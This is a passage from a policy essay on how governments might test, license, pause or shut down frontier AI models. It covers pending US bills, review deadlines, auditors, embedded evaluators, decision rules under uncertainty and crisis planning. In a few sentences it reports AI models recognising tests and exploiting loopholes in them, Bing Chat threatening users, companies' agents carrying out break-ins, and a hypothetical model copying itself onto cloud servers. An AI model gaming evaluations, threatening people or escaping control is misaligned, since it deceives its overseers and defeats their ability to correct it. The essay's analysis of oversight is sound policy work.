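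Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing. Such a law would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to satisfy the regulator that a model isn't an imminent danger, whereas FRONTIER requires the government to show that it is. This shift matters a lot when a danger is hard to demonstrate in time.

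The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

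However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 196 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 7 to 70 in that time. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. But until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to rely on other sources to know when to use that power.

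The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, requires developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and lets the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to that attack, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

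For the bill to apply, an operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no such earnings, so the bill would not cover it in its first months, when people know least about it, unless officials treated it as a version of an older system. And no company can switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published.

### Slowing the use of models in research

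Only one of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, directly limits the pace of research inside a company. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would also do this. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants risk assessments for internal training and use, tests by government bodies or licensed third parties, and a power to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. He also suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors.

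A rough calculation shows how much the wait would delay the next model. In the earlier example, a company normally took 180 days to build a new model, but model A doubled the pace of research, so model B was ready on day 90. If the company could not use A for research until day 60, it would do 60 days' work at the old pace and the remaining 120 days' work in 60 days, so B would be ready on day 120. A 90-day wait would postpone B to day 135. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on itself, which in this example would postpone B only to day 97.

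The wait also gives testers time. The agency in the example needed 45 days to examine A. If it got access on day 0, it would finish before either of the longer waits ended. Under a 14-day wait, the company's researchers would have been using A for a month by the time the agency finished.

Amodei's plan is much broader than a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary decisions like those in June, but it adds a step to the government's response, and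 the judge would have to weigh the same difficult technical evidence.

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues for the permanent ban he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids the question of how long a review should take, but someone would still have to recognise which models it covers.

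### Prospects for the bills

The bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats then take control of both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because the White House stays Republican. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

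Congress can draft a bill quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed this as fast for Congress on any subject. But the act was still not law 134 days after its introduction.

### When the reviewers run out of time

The most important detail in a testing law may be what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Suppose a law allows 60 days for a review, as the American AI Security Act would with its 30-day extension. Four developers submit models on the same day to an agency with two teams, each of which needs 45 days to examine a model properly. The teams finish the first two models on day 45, so they are a third of the way through the other two when the deadline arrives on day 60.

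If the rules allow release when the teams miss the deadline, the two remaining models can go on sale that day, even if the last 30 days of testing would have revealed a problem. If the rules forbid release, both models must wait until day 90, even if nothing is wrong with them.

Now suppose four more models arrive every 60 days. Under the permissive rule, the teams drop the unfinished reviews and turn to the next batch, so half of all models reach the public with a third of their review done. Under the strict rule, each batch takes 90 days to review, but a new one arrives every 60, so the queue keeps growing. The last model in the sixth batch would wait 240 days.

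If models can be released when the agency doesn't finish testing them in time, a developer with something to hide could submit its model when the agency is busy. If release has to wait for approval, a staff shortage would delay it, which would hurt network defenders who want the newest model to find flaws in their own software. A government could also punish a company by leaving its model unreviewed, and a long queue would create pressure to approve models carelessly.

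With four teams, the agency in the example would meet every deadline, and the default would hardly matter. Legislators could make developers pay for the extra teams, as New York does for its reporting office. They could also set different defaults for different kinds of release. After a missed deadline, a company might be free to sell access to a limited group of customers but not to publish the weights, because only access can be withdrawn later.

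### How approval works for medicines

American medicines law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 act, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. If a less stubborn reviewer had let the 60 days run out, the company could have started selling thalidomide long before then.

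Since Congress changed the rule in 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. But it can still usually begin testing a drug on people without that approval, 30 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency orders it to wait. The stricter rule applies once many more people would take the drug.

Before applying for approval, the company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then on a few volunteers, and then on larger groups of patients. The patient trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. FDA staff examine the results, often including the raw data, and approve the drug for particular uses. They can restrict or withdraw it later if problems appear.

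This system deals well with company secrecy because a company that wants to sell its drug has to give the regulator its evidence, and any gaps count against the company. Hatheway uses drug trials as an example of the independent verification that AI lacks, but notes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. An AI regulator would therefore struggle to check the evidence without borrowing people or equipment from the industry.

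Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), doubt that regulators can simply copy the FDA's approval system for frontier models. One difficulty is defining the product, since developers keep updating their models. Requiring a new approval for every change would make the queue in the example above much longer, but requiring none would let a developer win approval for one version and sell a very different one.

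They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can count heart attacks in two groups of patients, but nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes, so a regulator has to rely on stand-ins such as simulated attacks. A model can also harm people who never chose to use it. UK AISI's July tests affected outsiders even though the institute was trying to measure the danger. A regulator might therefore need to approve the conditions for testing the most capable models as well as their sale.

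Responsibility is also more spread out for AI models than for drugs. One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third connect it to a hospital's computers. And approval before sale would come too late to affect a developer's internal use of a model, whereas a drug has no effect while it sits in a warehouse.

These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's procedure exactly, but weaker reasons to reject approval altogether. Methods for proving that a drug works were also much less settled before regulators began to demand proof. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties. Approval is also easier to justify for a narrow, irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights of a model that has solved a hard cyber range, than as a general certificate of safety.

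### Private auditors

Governments that lack staff can require companies to hire outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam. In these compliance audits, the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations. A developer whose safety plan omitted cyberattacks could pass an audit of whether it had followed the plan, even if its model could take over a company's network. For the largest developers, the July version of the FRONTIER Act also requires the verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

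California's auditor registry can help developers and officials find qualified firms if its entry rules are strict enough, but being listed doesn't make a firm competent to test a frontier model. Few organisations can do this work, and a shortage of auditors would produce the same queues as a shortage of officials. Amuse on X warns that if only a handful of firms may inspect models, and each appointment takes months, the shortage can work like a ban on new companies. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this risk by requiring the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the market for auditors every year.

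Private auditors, like testing contractors, have a reason not to upset the developers who pay them. Anthropic's October draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of more work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad ones. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund, and it could recheck a few audits each year for quality.

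Even an honest auditor may have little effect. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Under the White House accord, for instance, a company could release its model after an alarming audit without breaking a federal testing law. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. Officials would need a legal duty to enforce, and the accord does not appear to create one.

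### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can see its unreleased models. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, and Anthropic already hosts some. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners modelled on those who supervise large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons as they are made.

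An embedded evaluator could have noticed a half-trained model's first successful attack on the day it happened. In the earlier example, this might remove most of the 15 days for reporting and some of the 45 for interpretation, since the evaluator would already know the model. They could also watch how much the company's researchers rely on AI, which a visitor running cyber tests would miss. Evaluators still could not read everything, because hundreds of agents can produce more text in a day than a small team can read in a year.

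Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day find it harder to stay independent, because they make friends there, may hope for a job, and depend on the company to explain its systems. The US nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant for similar reasons. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that the monitors inside AI companies should be "truly independent". Government employees, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not be paid by the company, although they could still want to work there later.

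Evaluators also need permission to tell somebody what they find. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If an evaluator found the danger on day 5 of a 60-day assessment, the report might not be due until day 63. Starting the 72 hours at discovery would avoid this delay.

### Britain and the European Union

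In Britain the decision to release a model still rests with the developer, whatever UK AISI finds.

The EU does not require approval before release either. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send the AI Office a safety report, but they can sell the model without waiting for a favourable answer. The Commission acts mainly after release, when it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. That could work well for a model that customers reach through the developer's computers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

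## Whether governments must identify a danger before acting

California's duty to publish safety plans and the EU's duty to notify the Commission of large models both apply whether or not anyone has evidence against a particular model. The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument, that regulation must always wait for testers, whistleblowers or victims to identify a danger, is therefore false as a description of existing law. But these duties place a fairly light burden on companies, and stronger measures can require more evidence. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model only after somebody has concluded that the model is dangerous enough to justify it. Legislators may also reasonably want more evidence before they halt a training run or forbid a company to publish a model's weights, and by the time they have it, the measure may be useless.

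### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act on weak evidence, they may adopt needless or even harmful rules and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

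Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a government that delays a decision for a year might have less reason to trust the new test results than the old ones.

Companies have already acted without identifying a danger. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The results of the biology trial came out months later and did not settle whether the safeguards had been necessary. The safeguards were a sensible precaution because they cost much less than withholding the models would have.

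### A rule for deciding when to act

The simplest rule is to act now if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that a catastrophe will happen if the government does nothing, L is the loss that the measure would avert in that case, and C is the cost of the measure. The cost includes the benefits people lose when a useful model reaches them late.

This rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually act later. If it waits, it may learn that the danger isn't real and save the cost, or it may learn too late that the danger is real. Let s be the chance that, if the danger is real, the government finds out and can still act in time. Waiting is then worth p × s × (L − C), because the government pays only if it acts. Acting now is worth p × L − C. The government should therefore act now if that value is positive and

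p × L − C > p × s × (L − C)

If waiting closes no options, s equals 1 and waiting is always better, however bad the catastrophe would be. If it closes every option, s equals 0 and only the simple rule remains.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. In the starting case, p is 1%, L is $500 billion, C is $2 billion and s is 50%. Each later row changes one input.

| Case | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
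|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | Act now |
| Probability of 0.1% | −$1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Wait |
| Probability of 5% | $23.0 billion | $12.5 billion | Act now |
| Cost of $20 billion | −$15.0 billion | $2.4 billion | Wait |
| 80% chance of still being in time | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion | Wait |

With the other inputs unchanged, the answer switches when the probability falls below about 0.8%, or when the chance of still being in time rises above about 60%. The answer usually depends most on the probability, because people disagree about it far more than about the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That gap is enough to reverse the decision in the example. When people roughly agree on the probability,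 the chance of still being in time often determines the answer, so how much evidence a government can reasonably demand depends partly on how fast it can respond.

The formula assumes that an early rule works as well as a later, better-informed one. If an early rule averted only half as much loss because officials knew less, acting now would be worth only $0.5 billion in the starting case, and waiting would be better. The formula also assumes that the government never acts on a false alarm after waiting, which makes waiting look better than it is.

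A government can also spend money to make waiting safer. Suppose that $0.1 billion buys a system of reports and tests that raises the chance of acting in time from 50% to 80%. Waiting with that system is worth about $3.9 billion, more than either original choice. The system would pay for itself if the probability of catastrophe were above about 0.07%, less than a tenth of the probability needed to justify acting at once. So someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could consistently support the system while opposing the more expensive measure.

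The rule becomes hard to use when the loss is human extinction. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any cost, and the same argument would justify measures against every other imaginable catastrophe. A sensible government would want some evidence that a particular route to extinction is plausible before relying on such a calculation.

Another difficulty is that nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with medicines. A drug regulator already knows what liver damage looks like and has to estimate how often a new drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and an analyst who counts only past events will put the risk of catastrophe close to zero.

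Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method could restrain pessimists as well as optimists, since an unlikely chain of events looks less likely once somebody has to spell out every step. But car bombs and contaminated buildings have precedents, and an underwriter pricing the escape of an AI model would have much less evidence to use.

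### How much proof to demand

In 2024, several members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop the evidence from appearing.

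Governments may lack evidence of AI dangers partly because companies control much of that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email can cause the company to lose a lawsuit. Some evidence will therefore never be recorded unless the law requires it.

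Another reason is that a good record may be weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the calculation used earlier for failed cyberattacks.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The example shows that people can demand proof to delay action, but not that everyone who demands it is stalling. Scientists had already built a strong case against smoking by 1965, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

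Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process rules limit how developers work, for instance by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. The calculation above supports their argument, provided that process rules impose little burden and somebody reads the results.

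Advocates of evidence-based policy mostly don't oppose this. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues object that the article's proposals are vague and that five of its 17 authors had industry ties it did not list. The authors later added a note acknowledging that some of them had unlisted affiliations. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Other advocates want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers from legal action, all of which would produce evidence.

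The main disagreement is about which rules impose a small enough burden to adopt early. A compulsory test before release can act as a temporary ban if the testers have a long queue, even though it is written as a process rule. Advocates of evidence-based regulation also want governments to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This measure is useful for assessing AI's help with weapons, but much less useful for loss of control, because search engines can't escape their developers' control and so offer little basis for comparison.

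Other critics think existential risk is too speculative to guide policy. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecaster's 3% lacks the kind of evidence behind an engineer's estimate of the chance of a flood. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still makes an implicit judgement about it. If it rejects a measure that would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.8%, it is acting as if the probability is no higher than that.

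Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about how to choose measures. When nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, they prefer policies that reduce the uncertainty or make society more resilient, such as stronger cyber defences, because these are useful even if the catastrophe never happens. Their approach leads to many of the early steps that Casper and colleagues support.

### The 2023 pause letter

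People who think governments should wait often point to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The laboratories didn't pause, and governments didn't impose a moratorium.

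On one reading, the letter was a false alarm. Developers have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and by December 2026 none had caused a catastrophe. A moratorium would have delayed useful products and research. Officials who hear repeated warnings of this kind may also ignore the next one.

On the other reading, the signatories complained that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and they wanted time to agree on safety rules. They never predicted a catastrophe within six months. The break-ins by companies' own agents in 2026 seem to support their complaint more than refute it.

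The absence of an AI catastrophe since 2023 is weak evidence that the risk is low. It counts heavily only against people who thought a catastrophe was likely by now. If someone in 2023 had thought the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 was equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, three years without one would, by Bayes' rule, lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 48.7%. If the higher figure had been 50%, their confidence in it would have fallen to about 33%.

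The second reading fits the letter's wording better. Even so, the signatories could have proposed the wrong remedy for a real danger. They didn't specify a test that a laboratory could pass to resume training, and six months might have ended with no agreement on safety rules.

### Asbestos, influenza and swine flu

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is probably the best-known review of governments that acted too late. Its chapter on asbestos describes a century of warnings.

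| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust is harming workers |
| 1906 | A French report describes about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory |
| 1911 and 1917 | British officials look into the matter and find too little evidence for further action |
| 1930 | A British study finds lung disease in two-thirds of long-serving workers at one factory |
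| 1931 | Britain introduces dust controls, but only in asbestos manufacturing |
| 1955 | Richard Doll establishes that asbestos workers have a high risk of lung cancer |
| 1959–60 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, another cancer |
| 1999 | Britain and the EU adopt bans on the remaining forms of asbestos |

Britain first controlled asbestos 33 years after Deane's warning and fully banned it 101 years after. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when its link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion.

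The asbestos case is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. Deane had seen sick workers, whereas most warnings of an AI catastrophe rest on tests and arguments. On the other hand, late rules on asbestos and cars still prevented some harm, and late rules on AI might not.

Governments failed on asbestos largely because they did not act on what inspectors and doctors had already reported. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from an American university, contrasts such failures to act with failures to detect a danger. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and no agency was watching for anything like it. In 1946 everyone understood the danger of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international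 control. Better detection would have helped with the self-copying program but not with nuclear weapons.

Before COVID-19, the British government had identified the danger of a pandemic but prepared for the wrong kind. An influenza pandemic had been at the top of its list of risks for more than a decade. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the government suggested that pandemic influenza might kill up to 750,000 people in the UK, and an emerging infectious disease up to 100. COVID-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000.

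The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had built its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, around a single forecast of an influenza pandemic, and it was too inflexible to be much use in 2020. They did rehearse in 2016 for an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recalls ignored warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima nuclear accident. These cases are all famous because something terrible followed. The article concedes that not every warning justifies drastic action. Judging how much trust warnings deserve would also require counting the ones that came to nothing, and few people write histories of those.

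The European Environment Agency tried to correct for this in a second volume in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were. This is some evidence that critics exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the researchers looked only at alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all warnings. And when a government acts and no harm follows, it is often hard to tell whether the danger was imaginary or the action worked.

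One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, some developed a serious nerve disorder associated with it, and the pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they needed to at the start. Officials could have kept most of the benefit of early action and avoided most of the harm by ordering and storing the vaccine, then starting injections only if the disease spread.

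### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, that a specified capability or event will trigger a specified safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed a version for governments and companies in 2024, used the example of an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company might promise not to release such a model without safeguards that reliably block that help. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about whether a model will ever have that capability.

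Fixing the response in advance also saves time. In the earlier example of the cyberattack model, an agency that already had legal powers had 30 days to decide. If a preset rule cut this to two days, the government would finish 68 days before the weights were published instead of 40.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also note that Anthropic will now slow down only if its rivals take verifiable measures. A company can change what it has promised to do at a threshold when keeping the promise becomes expensive, which is a good reason to put the most important commitments in law.

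Governments also need plans of their own. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government agree in advance on which events should trigger an emergency response, and hold regular drills. They thought a threat needed only to be plausible to be worth preparing for. In one of their scenarios, a company's model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact, so the plan includes a hotline with staff who would understand their concerns. Such a hotline costs very little and would be useful in many emergencies.

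If-then rules bring back part of the identification problem. Officials no longer need to predict when a model will become dangerous, but they still need a test to detect when it has. As the evidence on testing shows, a model's failure on such a test is weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

A hypothetical example shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose that 10 out of 500 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. The test would flag nine dangerous models and 49 safe ones, and miss one dangerous model. About five out of six alarms would be false. This many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm led only to closer testing, but if each one led to a ban, companies and legislators would soon demand a looser rule.

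It therefore makes sense for governments to match their response to the strength of the evidence. They could require more testing after a weak sign of danger, restrict access to the model after a stronger one, and block publication of its weights after a completed attack. They could also require a safeguard unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This would catch more dangerous models but cause more false alarms.

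In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha describes how uncertain thresholds can also undermine cooperation. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups of players could avoid a shared disaster if they contributed enough money between them. When they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI companies could behave similarly, each unsure whether a model has crossed a danger line and unwilling to stop alone.

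Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for the same set of scenarios. A public authority could then find gaps, such as a company that expects a cloud provider to shut down a rogue model when the provider has no plan to do so. Companies might also have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would make promises easier to compare and harder to break, but the authority would still need evidence that a trigger had occurred before it could take a company's bond.

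Governments can act without first identifying a danger if they use triggers that don't depend on judging what a model can do, such as a compute threshold or a company's plan to publish a model's weights. But these triggers catch many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so they suit inexpensive duties better than bans.

Triggers also fail if nobody has thought of the danger. The former head of CISA proposes a weekly council in which technical, intelligence and security officials and AI companies would review incidents and near misses and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. A single White House official would then have to decide what to do. The council might notice a pattern that no written trigger covers, though it would depend on companies sharing incidents promptly.

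### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate quickly and competently if they need to. They assume that transformative AI (AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did) is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some regulation and that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate it.

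Their proposals include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, information sharing between allied governments, pre-release testing of models, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Like storing the swine flu vaccine, these measures raise the chance that a government that waits will still be able to act in time.

Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost. This is plausible for a whistleblower channel, but less so for compulsory testing. They also argue that, because so much is at stake, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. That goes too far, since a government with a limited number of experts has to choose between measures that all sound worthwhile.

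A government also cannot keep its options open indefinitely without restricting anyone. If a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, officials can preserve the option of controlling it only by stopping publication, which is the kind of heavy regulation that Winter and Bullock hope to postpone. Their approach works best before such a decision arises. Once it does, the government has to decide with whatever evidence it has.

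A government could use flexible powers and privileged information to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The unexplained export controls of June 2026 show why companies might fear this. Clear legal limits and a right of appeal would make such abuse less likely, but would also slow the government down a little.

### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues start with what a government would need to be able to do, rather than which disaster is most likely. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the model down.

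The British government's existing approach makes such scenarios easy to miss. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit is the more serious problem. A danger that officials expected in three years would be excluded, even though the EU's rules for general-purpose models took more than three years to become enforceable. The likelihood limit would exclude fewer risks if officials trusted outside forecasts. The biology experts in the study described earlier put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, which is 300 times the limit. But officials who can't estimate a risk's likelihood may have no way to include it.

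The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They wanted varied scenarios so that the plan would not rely on a single forecast, which Britain's influenza plan did.

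They then defined 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target. "Contain deployment", for example, is the ability to cut off a model that people are using. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can rank the capabilities by its own priorities, for instance by favouring those that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, or those that matter in the worst ones.

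Mengesha and colleagues have tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, which their own team rated at most twice each. They judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Governments could rely more on existing institutions in biological and cyber emergencies, while loss of control and concentration of power left larger gaps. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were all needed at once, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail.

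Coordination, which includes getting the right institutions to act and organising a joint response with other countries, ranked near the top under most priorities. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check whether it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps require few resources, and the confusion over OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggests they would be useful even in a minor incident.

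The apparent agreement between different priorities is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five ranking rules count a capability as useful if it is at least partly effective, which made similar lists likely. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination may be a good capability to build first because it helps a little in almost every scenario, but it will not stop a dangerous model by itself.

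The ratings are also largely educated guesses, since no government has dealt with most of these emergencies. A different team might choose different scenarios and get a different ranking, because a capability looks more valuable when more of the scenarios need it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't hold strongly to their results. A full exercise with several experts would require thousands of judgements, which is a lot to ask of the few experts governments already struggle to hire.

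Under this method, a government must still decide when to use a capability. For example, a government with a trained containment team and the legal power to shut down a model would still have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to shut down. But it could make that decision in the first days of an emergency, without first having to find the team or pass the law.
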